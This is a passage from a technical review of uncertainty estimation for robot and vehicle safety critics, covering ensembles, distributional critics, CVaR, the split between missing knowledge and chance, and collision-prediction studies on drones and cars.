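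The defence holds only if unlearned states rank high in uncertainty, and the loss doesn't guarantee that. Good rankings may not depend on the evidential construction. When Meinert and colleagues repeated the depth experiment, the epistemic estimate was almost the same as the width of the Student-t distribution, which would normally describe noise. They then trained an ordinary network to predict only a depth and a noise level. With longer training, its noise estimate became less calibrated but better at separating outdoor scenes from indoor ones. Outdoor scenes are a much larger change than a glass door in a familiar corridor, so a designer who relies on the ranking would have to test it on changes that small.

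## Separating missing knowledge from chance

The second premise of the argument for uncertainty flags is that the estimate rises because of missing knowledge rather than chance in the outcome. An ensemble offers a simple way to calculate the uncertainty from each source separately, but the calculation is less reliable than it looks.

### Two bridges

Suppose that $M$ critics each predict a probability $p_m$ that crossing a bridge will end in an accident, and let $\bar p$ be their mean. The outcome is 0 or 1, so its variance under the mean prediction is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* is one of several recent works that split this variance into two parts, which for an ensemble are

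$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2}_{\text{missing knowledge}}$$

The first part is the variance that each critic expects from chance, averaged over the critics. The second is the square of their spread.

The critics were trained on hundreds of recorded crossings of an icy bridge, half of which ended in an accident. They all return 0.5, so the chance part is 0.25 and the squared spread is 0. For a bridge with no recorded crossings, half the critics return 0 and the other half return 1, so the chance part is 0 and the squared spread is 0.25.

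The total is 0.25 on both bridges, and both call for caution because a mean risk of 0.5 is above any sensible threshold. But more data help only on the unseen bridge, where a single inspection could show which half of the critics is right. Another hundred crossings of the icy bridge would just confirm that the risk is 0.5. A flag that calls an engineer or starts data collection should therefore respond to the spread, while a speed limit can respond to both parts.

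For a yes-or-no critic, total uncertainty depends only on $\bar p$, so a threshold on it adds no information beyond the mean risk estimate. Suppose five critics all return 0.1 in one state, while four return 0 and one returns 0.5 in another. The mean risk is 0.1 and the total uncertainty is 0.09 in both states. The spread is 0 in the first state and 0.2 in the second, so only the spread can flag the second without also flagging the first.

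The formula also requires the critic's outputs to be probabilities. A critic with a discount of 0.8 returns 0.64 for a crash that is certain to happen in two steps, and the formula would then attribute a variance of $0.64\times0.36=0.23$ to chance when the true value is zero. The formula is better suited to fixed-horizon classifiers and undiscounted critics.

Many papers use entropy instead of variance:

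$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)+I$$

The last term, $I$, is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of critic. It measures how much learning which critic is right would reduce the uncertainty about the outcome, on average. With logarithms to base 2, the icy bridge has 1 bit of chance and no mutual information, and the unseen bridge has the reverse.

The two versions can rank states differently. Two critics that return 0.45 and 0.55 have the same spread as two that return 0.01 and 0.11, but the mutual information of the second pair is about five times as large. This is arguably an advantage of entropy for a safety filter, because the filter blocks the action whether the risk is 0.45 or 0.55.

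### Critics that learn a range of outcomes

A distributional critic predicts the whole range of possible outcomes, often as a list of quantiles, whereas an ordinary critic predicts only their average. Training for the 10 per cent quantile penalises predictions that are too high nine times as heavily as those that are too low, so the prediction settles at the value that a tenth of outcomes fall below.

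Designers can score an action by the bad end of this range. The usual score is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean of the worst outcomes. For a return $Z$, where low values are bad, with quantile function $F_Z^{-1}$ and a tail share $\alpha$, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, tested agents driving a simulated 12-metre truck across a road where obstacles hid the approaching cars. The reward was 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision. In sparse traffic, an agent that maximised the mean return drove through at full speed and collided in 10.8 per cent of test runs. An agent that maximised the mean return over the worst half of outcomes (the CVaR) slowed down, collided in 0.1 per cent of runs, and took 24 seconds instead of 16.

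A rough calculation shows why the score changed the behaviour. At full speed, about nine runs in ten earn 10 and one loses 10, for a mean of 8. The worst half of the runs contains all the collisions, so its mean is 6. Slowing down delays the reward by about eight seconds, which reduces it to 6.6 at a discount of 0.95 per second. Slowing down is therefore worse than full speed when scored by the mean of all runs, but better when scored by the mean of the worst half.

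A single distributional critic can learn the risk of a hidden car because hidden cars appear in its training data. The glass door does not, so the range of outcomes the critic predicts there is an extrapolation, just as an ordinary critic's average would be. That range may be narrow and include only good outcomes. Detecting missing knowledge requires several distributional critics and a measure of how much they disagree.

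How designers combine the critics matters a great deal. Suppose that crossing a bridge safely earns 10 and an accident costs 10, and score both bridges by the worst quarter of outcomes:

| Score for crossing | Icy bridge | Unseen bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the critics' separate CVaRs | −10 | 0 |
| CVaR after pooling the critics' distributions | −10 | −10 |
| Spread of the critics' mean returns | 0 | 10 |

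Averaging the separate CVaRs penalises chance but not ignorance. Pooling the distributions first penalises both, without telling them apart.

### Two thresholds for a truck

Hoel and colleagues' Ensemble Quantile Networks (EQN) agent measures missing knowledge and chance separately. It has ten distributional critics, each with a fixed random prior function and its own sample of the data. It measures chance by averaging the critics' quantile functions and taking the variance across quantiles, and missing knowledge by taking the variance of the critics' mean returns. If either variance exceeds its threshold, the truck that the agent controls stops before the intersection if it still can.

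In dense traffic of the kind used in training, the results were as follows, with thresholds given as standard deviations of the return:

| Threshold on chance | Threshold on ignorance | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| 1.5 | none | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 1.0 | none | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Removing the last collisions added 24 seconds per crossing with a stricter limit on uncertainty from chance, but less than two seconds with a limit on uncertainty from missing knowledge. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations were so rare in training that the critics had never learned them well. The counts are small, since 0.3 per cent is three collisions in 1,000 test runs, but among the driving studies covered here, this is the clearest practical benefit of separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

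They also tested ignorance alone. They removed the hidden cars to keep chance small, and raised the traffic's top speed from the 15 metres per second used in training to as much as 25. Without a threshold on ignorance, collisions increased as the traffic got faster, but a strict enough threshold prevented this. For a similar agent with ordinary critics, such a threshold cut collisions almost to zero, although more runs ended with the truck still waiting. But the network received each car's speed as a number, so the unfamiliar speeds were much easier to detect than a glass door in a camera image.

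### Treating both as risk

A designer who only wants caution may not need to separate missing knowledge from chance. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a small off-road car with an ensemble of distributional critics and scored its actions by the CVaR of the critics' pooled distribution. They proved that this score is never higher than the average of the critics' separate CVaRs, and the difference comes from the critics' disagreement. The method also increases the entropy of predicted returns for actions beyond the car's current speed limit, and raises the limit only as the score allows.

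In one simulated run that ended in a rollover, one ensemble member predicted the danger two steps earlier. The mean return stayed high, but the CVaR of the pooled distribution fell sharply. Designers hope for this kind of warning from an ensemble, although the other members missed the danger entirely.

Over 250,000 training steps with RACER, the car failed 69 times on flat ground and 100 times on bumpy ground. Without the parts that handle missing knowledge, it failed 122 and 165 times. A baseline with an SQRL-style safety critic failed 245 and 265 times, though Stachowicz and Levine note that SQRL is meant to use earlier training data, which this setting did not provide. On a real one-tenth-scale car, RACER had two crashes in training, neither above 2 metres per second, while a standard method had four, two of them above that speed. The critics kept learning from each new failure, so these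 counts are weaker evidence of how a critic would perform in a state it had not learned about once training had ended.

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards separating missing knowledge from chance, but then combines them into a single number. Its framework, RUDC, uses five distributional critics for a simulated car that has to cross intersections without traffic lights. RUDC computes each critic's CVaR, the average of the worst quarter of its predicted outcomes. It treats the variance of the CVaRs across critics as missing knowledge, and the variance within each critic's worst quarter, averaged over the critics, as chance. It then adds the two variances and uses the square root of the sum to adjust a control barrier function, a rule that limits how quickly the car may approach the edge of a safe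 region. The rule loosens when the total is below its 95th percentile and tightens when it is above.

The best version completed 86 per cent of left turns across dense traffic, with violations in 8 per cent. Without the barrier rule, violations rose to 16 per cent. With a rule of fixed strictness, the car usually stalled and completed only about 9 per cent of these turns. Adapting the rule therefore worked better than removing it or using that fixed strictness. But Li, Yu and colleagues did not compare the adaptive rule with a looser fixed rule, or with one that responds only to epistemic uncertainty, so it is unclear whether calculating two uncertainties helped. Seo and colleagues did compare epistemic with total uncertainty, for a filter based on a world model.

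### The same signal in the other direction

Exploration gives a stronger reason to separate missing knowledge from chance. An exploring agent should try the unseen bridge, under supervision, and avoid the icy one, because it would learn nothing from crossing the icy one again.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q, which uses disagreement in this way. Each of several cost critics predicts a set of quantiles. For every quantile, COX-Q takes the mean over the critics and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation. It then averages the quantiles in the high-cost tail. Disagreement therefore lowers an action's estimated cost during exploration, whereas a safety filter would treat it as a warning. To keep this optimism from leading into danger, COX-Q looks for changes to an action that improve both reward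 and cost, and it can shorten its exploratory steps when the mean predicted cost would exceed the limit.

In a driving simulator, COX-Q had 1,123 collisions and road departures while learning to cross an intersection, while a rival form of optimistic exploration had 3,589. After training, COX-Q collided in 12 of 2,000 test runs and the rival in 18. Each figure comes from one training run. Both methods used the same type of critic, so the gain came from the exploration rule and not from a better measure of missing knowledge. Li, Kooij and Spaan name the reliability of that measure as their main limitation. Their cost critics also underestimated danger early in training on navigation tasks where costs were rare, and the agent then violated the cost limits regardless of how it explored.

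### How ignorance turns into noise

In temporal-difference training, ignorance about a later state can enter a critic's target as if it were chance. Suppose a road leads from a junction straight to the unseen bridge, where half the critics predict a certain accident and half predict none. The robot has driven from the junction to the bridge many times but never crossed. With no discount, the correct risk at the junction is the same as at the bridge, and the critics should disagree about it just as strongly. Whether they do depends on how the designer builds the targets:

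- If each critic uses its own prediction for the bridge, half learn a risk of 0 at the junction and half learn 1. The disagreement survives.
- If the critics share a target that pools all their predicted distributions, every critic learns that an accident happens half the time. The junction now looks like the road to an icy bridge.
- If the critics share a target that averages their distributions quantile by quantile, every critic learns a certain outcome halfway between an accident and none. Both kinds of uncertainty disappear.

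EQN and RACER train each critic on its own target. COX-Q pools its critics' quantiles, and Li, Kooij and Spaan warn that this may make the critics too similar on inputs near the edge of their training data. RUDC averages the quantiles of its five critics. Its random priors and different data samples preserve some disagreement, but they do not pass back the disagreement about the bridge.

Separate targets do not fully remove the problem. A critic's estimate for the next state keeps changing as the critic learns, so the same recorded step produces different targets at different times. A distributional critic may temporarily predict a wider range of outcomes to fit this variation, and a designer would mistake the extra width for chance.

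In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) tested how well standard methods separate epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge) from aleatoric uncertainty (chance). They proposed that epistemic uncertainty should fall as an agent trains in one environment and rise in a very different one. An agent that explores according to epistemic uncertainty should also learn faster, and cope better with changed conditions, than one that explores according to aleatoric uncertainty. They then added dropout, an ensemble, a Gaussian process on learned features and an evidential network to the same value-learning agent, and trained it on three simple control tasks.

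In the exploration tests, every method that estimated both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty learned much faster when it sampled actions according to epistemic uncertainty, so the two estimates carried different information. In the other tests, the epistemic uncertainty of the two most popular methods, dropout and the ensemble, did not settle at lower values with training, and both methods were poor at recognising states of pure random noise. The Gaussian process and the evidential network recognised these states well, but the Gaussian process does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

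Only the evidential network passed all the tests. Unlike evidential heads that only output an amount of evidence, it fits a density model to the features of the training data and assigns little evidence where the density is low. Its success therefore supports measuring distance from the data more than it supports evidential losses. Disturbing the robot's actions was the hardest change for all four methods, which fits the example of the waxed floor.

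### Doubts about the measures

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the entropy formula but dispute what its parts mean. Suppose a critic has no information about a bridge and treats every risk between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Its total uncertainty is 1 bit, but the formula assigns 0.72 bits to chance and only 0.28 to missing knowledge. On the unseen bridge, the formula assigns the full bit to missing knowledge, even though the critics rule out every risk except 0 and 1. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance.

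Their second objection is more serious for a safety critic. The chance part is an average over the critics' predictions, so it is wrong when the predictions are wrong. The five critics at the glass door returned 0.02, 0.10, 0.65, 0.03 and 0.40. If these are collision probabilities from fixed-horizon classifiers, the total variance is 0.18, of which the formula attributes 0.12 to chance and 0.06 to missing knowledge. But the door is closed and the robot will certainly hit it, so the formula attributes two thirds of the uncertainty to chance when none of it is due to chance.

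Wimmer and colleagues also found in experiments that missing knowledge can be counted as chance. They trained image classifiers on growing shares of a dataset, from 1 to 100 per cent. The amount of chance in the data stayed the same, but in three of four cases the estimate of it fell as data accumulated. When they showed irregular polygons to networks trained on rectangles, a Laplace approximation attributed almost all the added uncertainty to missing knowledge, while an ensemble attributed part of it to chance. A robot that used the ensemble but ignored the chance part to avoid needless braking would miss that part of the warning.

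The variance formula avoids some of the faults found in the entropy measures. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) addresses the criticism of the entropy measures and proposes separate measures for each label. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts the variance version on the grounds that it avoids the faults Wimmer and colleagues identified. It does avoid one of them, because shifting all the critics' predictions by the same amount leaves their variance unchanged. But it does not give complete ignorance the highest value. If every risk from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the variance of the risk is 1/12, or about 0.08, compared with 0.25 on the unseen bridge. The variance formula also still counts some missing knowledge as chance, as the numbers at the glass door show.

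### Two estimates that move together

If the two estimates measure different things, they should often disagree about which inputs are uncertain. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For all twelve methods that predict a distribution over probabilities, including ensembles, dropout and evidential networks, the two parts of the entropy formula had rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, so images with a high value on one usually had a high value on the other.

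Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They argue that the rest comes from a flaw in the formulas. For a yes-or-no critic, the correlation arises partly because the two variances add up to a total fixed by the mean risk. At a mean risk of 0.02, neither variance can exceed 0.02, and both can grow as the mean rises towards 0.5.

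Mucsányi and colleagues got much better separation by using two unrelated estimators. One measured how far an image's features lay from those of the training data, and the other was an ordinary classifier's uncertainty. Their correlation was only 0.15. The distance measure had an unfair advantage at detecting altered images because its designers had tuned it on the same alterations, and this advantage vanished when the alterations became stronger. Its independence from chance is still useful and agrees with Charpentier and colleagues' results for density models.

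*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a similar success with separate estimators. The variance of an ensemble tracked the model's errors, while a separately learned estimate of ambiguity tracked disagreement among human annotators. The ambiguity estimate did so only where the training data included labels for that disagreement. A safety critic has no annotators, but its designers could measure chance directly, at least for states the simulator contains, by returning the simulator to the same state many times and recording how often a crash follows.

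There is still no agreement on what the two estimates should measure. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) derives both from whichever loss the designer uses to score predictions, so different losses give different splits. The model can compute both parts without labels, but computing the rest of the error, which compares the model with reality, requires knowing the truth.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of a reference with 13 partly synthetic datasets whose correct posterior is known. Researchers can use them to compare each uncertainty estimate with a true value, instead of judging it by whether it detects strange images. However, the true value depends on how uncertainty is defined, so the paper had to include several definitions.

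## Collision prediction for mobile robots and vehicles

Fixed-horizon collision classifiers are a good place to test the argument for uncertainty flags on robots. Their labels are observed outcomes, so faulty temporal-difference targets cannot explain their mistakes. The experiments mostly concern premise 1, that uncertainty rises where data are missing, and premise 3, that the risk estimate is right where uncertainty is low.

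### Slowing down where the critic is unsure

Kahn and colleagues wanted robots to learn about collisions by having gentle ones. Their predictor is a small network with two hidden layers of 40 units. On the quadrotor, it takes a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels and a planned sequence of velocities, and it outputs a logit $f$. Several copies train on different bootstrap samples of the record, and each copy runs with different dropout masks. The robot computes the mean and standard deviation of all the resulting logits and combines them into a cautious estimate of the collision probability:

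$$\tilde P=L\left(\mathbb{E}[f]+\lambda\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[f]}\right),\qquad L(y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}$$

With $\lambda=0$ the robot ignores its uncertainty, and larger values make it more cautious. A planner scores a fixed list of control sequences (190 for the quadrotor, 49 for a small car), carries out the first step of the cheapest one, and then plans again. The cost of a sequence with speed $v$ is

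$$C=C_{\text{task}}+\lambda_{\text{coll}}\,\tilde P\,v^2$$

where $C_{\text{task}}$ penalises departures from the desired speed. The squared speed lets the planner offset a higher risk by slowing down. If $\tilde P$ rises fifteenfold, for example, flying at about a quarter of the speed keeps the collision term the same. The robot therefore needs no separate recovery policy, provided that slow collisions do little damage.

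### Logits or probabilities

Kahn and colleagues measure the spread of the logits because the sigmoid function $L$ is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the logits have a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 3. The mean alone gives a collision probability of 0.02. With $\lambda=1$, the cautious estimate is $L(-1)$, or 0.27.

Measuring the spread on probabilities can hide such a disagreement. If two networks output logits of −10 and −4, the standard deviation of the logits is 3, but the probabilities are 0.00005 and 0.018, which differ by less than 0.02. With $\lambda=2$, the logit formula again gives $L(-1)=0.27$. Adding twice the standard deviation of the probabilities to their mean gives only 0.03.

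The logit formula can still miss a confident mistake. To raise the estimate to 0.3 with $\lambda=1$, the networks' logits need a standard deviation of about 3.2 if their mean is −4, but about 9.2 if it is −10. The safer an action looks on average, the more the networks' predictions have to differ before the robot slows down. A separate threshold on the logits' standard deviation would avoid this, but it might also flag familiar places where the networks all predict tiny risks of different sizes.

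### Learning around one obstacle

Kahn and colleagues simulated a quadrotor that had to fly forward past a single cylinder at 0.5 metres per second. The predictor consisted of 50 networks, and they ran each setting five times. With $\lambda=0$, the quadrotor approached the target speed but had fast collisions while learning. Positive values made the collisions slower. Large values delayed learning, and the quadrotor never reached its best performance.

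Kahn and colleagues replaced the uncertainty term with a constant, because any penalty on speed might have made the collisions gentler, even if the uncertainty estimate was meaningless. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the quadrotor worse at its task and no safer. A constant of 100 made it much safer but much worse at the task. Raising $\lambda_{\text{coll}}$ while ignoring uncertainty did not help either. They concluded that the estimate was responding to the quadrotor's surroundings.

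The control does not fully support that conclusion. A penalty that is the same everywhere but shrinks during training would also slow the early flights and let the later ones go faster. A constant penalty cannot do this, so its failure does not show whether the uncertainty was higher in the right places or just higher early in training.

Time constraints limited the predictor to five networks in the hardware experiments. A quadrotor learned to fly around one obstacle at up to 1.6 metres per second, starting from six piloted flights, two of which ended in crashes. When a crash was imminent, a pilot took over and the program recorded a collision. Over five experiments per setting, the quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions with $\lambda=2$ than with $\lambda=0$, especially at high speed, but its final performance was worse. Kahn and colleagues suggest that overly pessimistic uncertainty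 estimates may have been one reason.

The evidence from the car is weaker. With $\lambda=1$, it had 13 per cent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than with $\lambda=0$. Each setting had only two runs of about 15 minutes of driving, so the difference could easily be due to chance. After training, the car completed almost 70 per cent of its drives without a collision with both settings.

These robots risked collisions only in the surroundings where they learned. No experiment trained a robot around the first obstacle and then tested it on a new one, such as a glass door. The experiments therefore support using uncertainty to make training safer, but they hardly test premise 1 for a critic that has finished training.

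### Faulty sensors and uncooperative pedestrians

Lütjens and colleagues did change the conditions after training. Their simulated vehicle has to reach a goal without hitting a pedestrian, whose position, velocity and size it observes. Five LSTM networks, which keep a memory of earlier observations, predict the collision probability for each of 11 headings. Each network runs 20 times with different dropout masks, so every heading gets 100 predictions. Drawing them takes 32 milliseconds on average. The planner chooses the heading with the lowest cost:

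$$\lambda_v\,\mathrm{Var}(P)+\lambda_c\,\mathbb{E}[P]+\lambda_g\,t_{\text{goal}}$$

Here $P$ is the predicted collision probability and $t_{\text{goal}}$ is the time to reach the goal. The final weights are $\lambda_v=200$, $\lambda_c=25$ and $\lambda_g=2$. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so complete disagreement among the predictions adds 50 to the cost function, twice as much as a certain collision. The variance is not multiplied by the speed because slowing down is not always safe. As a result, the vehicle steers away from uncertain headings.

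During training, $\lambda_v$ starts at −50,000, which at first rewards the vehicle for trying actions it is uncertain about, and then rises steadily. In a hard test with an obstacle close to the starting point, a vehicle trained with a constant $\lambda_v$ learned a policy that collided in 80 per cent of runs.

In a first experiment, a simpler network was trained only with obstacles on the right. When an obstacle appeared on the left, the network wrongly rated some headings towards it as safe, but its uncertainty was high for those headings. A planner could then choose a safe heading with low uncertainty. Premise 1 held in this experiment, where the input was described by a single number.

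For the main tests, the pedestrian followed a standard rule under which both parties give way. Lütjens and colleagues then disturbed the observations in four ways. They compared the vehicle with a baseline trained in the same way but with $\lambda_v=0$. The uncertainty below is the variance summed over the 11 headings, so its maximum is 2.75:

| Condition | Uncertainty | Average per heading | Collisions compared with baseline |
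|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | 0.033 | Similar |
| Noise added to position and velocity | 0.820 | 0.075 | Fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | 0.125 | Fewer |
| 20 per cent of observations dropped | 1.93 | 0.175 | Similar |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | 0.219 | Fewer |

The uncertainty at least doubled in every disturbed condition, which supports premise 1 for sensor faults. But the risk estimate already provided some of this warning. An average variance of 0.219 is possible only if the average predicted risk is between about 0.32 and 0.68, so a filter with a risk threshold of 0.3 might have intervened often without any measure of uncertainty. At the glass door, however, the critic's risk estimate is only 0.02, so the warning has to come from the uncertainty.

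With dropped observations, the uncertainty was more than five times its normal value, yet the vehicle and the baseline both did well and had about the same number of collisions, though the baseline took longer to reach the goal. The LSTM's memory may have compensated for the missing observations, keeping its predictions good enough even though the input was novel. A designer who read the uncertainty as a measure of danger would have ranked dropped observations as more dangerous than added noise, although only the noise caused collisions that caution could prevent.

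The test with uncooperative pedestrians failed because the uncertainty did not rise significantly. Lütjens and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the behaviour may not have been new to the networks, because cooperative pedestrians also walk straight ahead while they are far away. In that case, the networks may have generalised well enough. Second, dropout tends to be overconfident, since the spread of its predictions can stay small even where no data trained the relevant weights.

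Under the first explanation, the missing flag is harmless only if the collision predictions were still right. Lütjens and colleagues give no collision counts for this test, so it doesn't show whether they were. While both walk straight ahead, a pedestrian who will later give way looks the same as one who won't, so the networks receive the same input and must return the same uncertainty, as with the waxed floor. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) similarly warns that in driving systems whose ensembles predict the next observation, a hidden vehicle may cause no disagreement if everything visible is easy to predict.

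Lütjens and colleagues computed the variance on probabilities rather than logits, which may also have contributed. On the probability scale, two logits of −10 and −4 give a variance of only 0.00008, for which the planner would add a penalty of 0.016. If most of the 100 predicted probabilities for the uncooperative pedestrian were close to 0, large differences between their logits would have barely affected the variance.

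### A separate detector for novel images

Richter and Roy (2017) argued in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* that ensembles, bootstrapping and dropout may not give accurate uncertainty estimates for inputs very different from the training data. They left the collision predictor unchanged and added a second network, an autoencoder, to recognise unfamiliar images.

An autoencoder has an encoder $E$, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder $D$, which tries to rebuild the image from that list. As *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) explains, the network learns to compress only the kinds of images in its training data, so it should rebuild other kinds badly. The reconstruction error serves as a novelty score:

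$$u(x)=\lVert x-D(E(x))\rVert^2$$

Above a threshold, Richter and Roy's robot stops using the collision predictor and returns to a simple, safe way of driving. It drove 50 per cent faster in familiar types of environment than with the safe behaviour alone, and in unfamiliar ones it drove cautiously and collected new training data. Richter's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, describes how such a robot can start with no training and gradually expand the range of environments familiar to it.

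This design removes one weakness of ensembles, because the flag doesn't depend on whether several critics extrapolate differently. It is still a novelty detector, so it would also flag a freshly painted wall that the critic judges correctly. It may also miss small changes. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the autoencoder's usual squared error is 0.001 per pixel, or 10 in total. If the reflections on a glass door change 50 pixels by 0.1 each, failing to reproduce them adds about 0.5. Ordinary variation between familiar images could easily be larger. The 50 per cent gain shows that the detector intervened rarely enough in familiar places to be useful, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous images the detector would catch.

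### Unfamiliar roads

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble on recordings of an expert driver, which was a simulator's autopilot. Each member $k$ estimates how likely the expert would be to drive a path $y$ in a scene $x$. They measured the uncertainty of a path as the variance of the log-likelihoods, $\log q_k(y\mid x)$, across the members.

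The ensemble members learn only from good driving, so the lack of recorded crashes does not make them agree that everything is safe. But they are not safety critics, because they have no data to tell whether a path the expert would never take is harmless or fatal.

Robust imitative planning takes each path's lowest score from any ensemble member and picks the path where this score is highest, after accounting for progress towards the goal. Suppose two members score path A at −1 and −20, and path B at −5 and −6. This method picks B, while a planner that used each path's highest score would pick A.

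Filos and colleagues trained the models in one simulated town and tested them on types of road that it did not contain. The table gives the share of drives that reached their destination without an accident or traffic violation:

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
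| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The gain on unusual turns is within the statistical uncertainty, with standard errors of 14 and 11 percentage points. The gain on roundabouts is more convincing. A planner that used the score from the most favourable member did worse there than a single model, so having several models did not help by itself. Averaging the log-likelihoods worked almost as well as taking the worst one, probably because one very low score also pulls down the average.

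To test whether uncertainty could serve as a warning, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes per method that had led to a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds before impact. They found that the ensemble's variance helped detect the coming crash, but a single model's likelihood did not. This is good evidence for premise 1 when the road layout changes, but such a change affects much more of the scene than a glass door does.

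The car crashed in scenes where a warning was available. Even the best planner failed on 58 per cent of roundabout drives, and Filos and colleagues acknowledge that using the uncertainty in planning is not always enough to recover. In an extended version, the car asks an expert to take over when the variance exceeds a threshold, then learns from the demonstration. Its success rate rose with more demonstrations.

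### From uncertain critics to geometric checks

Newer collision predictors work in much harder environments, but several of them use uncertainty for purposes other than detecting gaps in their training data. Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests*, flew a drone through Finnish forests with up to 2,220 trees per hectare. Three independently trained networks predict the collision probability for 256 short manoeuvres from a compressed depth image. The drone averages their predictions to make them more stable, but does not use their disagreement as a warning. It also evaluates the networks at several values near its estimated motion to allow for errors in that estimate, though this addresses noisy measurements more than missing training data.

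The networks sometimes produced unsafe commands, especially in unfamiliar or very cluttered surroundings. Del Col and colleagues therefore added a supervisor that divides the depth image into sectors and blocks every direction with an obstacle too close to the drone's path. The drone completed all 15 flights in a dense forest, where an older system had completed 5 of 15. In the hardest forest, it completed 12 of 15. They had also improved the steering, depth images and position estimates, so the supervisor accounts for only part of the improvement.

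*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines a learned policy with a safety shield, and tests them on a real drone. In the two easiest of four indoor environments, the drone succeeded in every trial, with ten trials at each target speed. The policy was trained only with static obstacles. With it, the drone completed ten real flights past a slowly moving obstacle without a collision, but only 64 per cent of simulated trials with many moving obstacles were successful.

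Such checks are independent of the critic's training data, so they can work for unfamiliar trees, but they depend on the sensor. Many branches in the hardest forest were too thin for the drone's depth camera to measure reliably, and a glass door may cause the same problem. The uncertainty signal would be most valuable in these cases, but a network that receives only the depth image has no additional information about the glass.

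Uncertainty about the critic remains a side issue, partly because of the computation needed to estimate it. *MonoMPC* (2025) predicts a distribution of distances to obstacles from a single camera and outperformed earlier systems on a real ground robot. It leaves uncertainty from missing knowledge to future work because ensembles require too much computation. *DUGM-R* (2026) uses a learned risk function to trigger a recovery policy among pedestrians, but the system's uncertainty is about the pedestrians' motion. Other designers use ensembles and assume premise 1. For instance, *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation* (2025) argues that random training makes the members diverse enough for their disagreement to reflect missing knowledge.

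### Crashes despite an uncertainty signal

To test premise 3, a researcher would have to collect the moments when uncertainty was low and count how often the critic had missed a coming collision. Most of the studies above measured something else. Kahn and colleagues counted crashes during learning, and Lütjens and colleagues measured average uncertainty under shifts they already knew about. Filos and colleagues worked backward from crashes, which can at least reveal crashes that came without a warning.

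Crash rates alone are weaker evidence. *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) tested a simulated drone that compresses its camera and depth images into features. Five prediction heads forecast the features at the next step, and a fallback slows the drone down when the heads disagree. The drone still crashed in 72 per cent of 180 missions.

All five heads share one frozen encoder, so feature collapse could make them agree on an unfamiliar image. The camera also covers only 73 degrees, so disagreement about its image cannot reveal a tree beside the drone. In 26 to 36 per cent of decisions, the drone was heading outside this view or in a direction without a valid depth reading. Some crashes may also have been ordinary mistakes in a familiar kind of forest. The crash rate does not show which of these causes mattered, or how often the heads disagreed before a crash.

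A shield with no learned parts did much better. It keeps obstacles in memory for 15 seconds after they leave the camera's view and limits movement towards them. On the same missions, it cut the crash rate to 22 per cent and raised the success rate from 21 to 52 per cent, but timeouts rose from 3 to 23 per cent.

Lee's heads can disagree about future features without disagreeing about collision risk. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, measured the effect of this difference on a simulated robot that used a laser scanner to avoid fixed and moving obstacles. Its planner penalised paths on which an ensemble disagreed about the robot's next observations. The strongest penalty raised the collision rate from 26 to 34 per cent over 200 episodes. The robot had moved towards predictable places, some of which were close to obstacles. Replacing the disagreement with a small network trained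 on past collisions reduced the rate to 14 per cent, and using the shortest predicted laser distance reduced it to 1 per cent.

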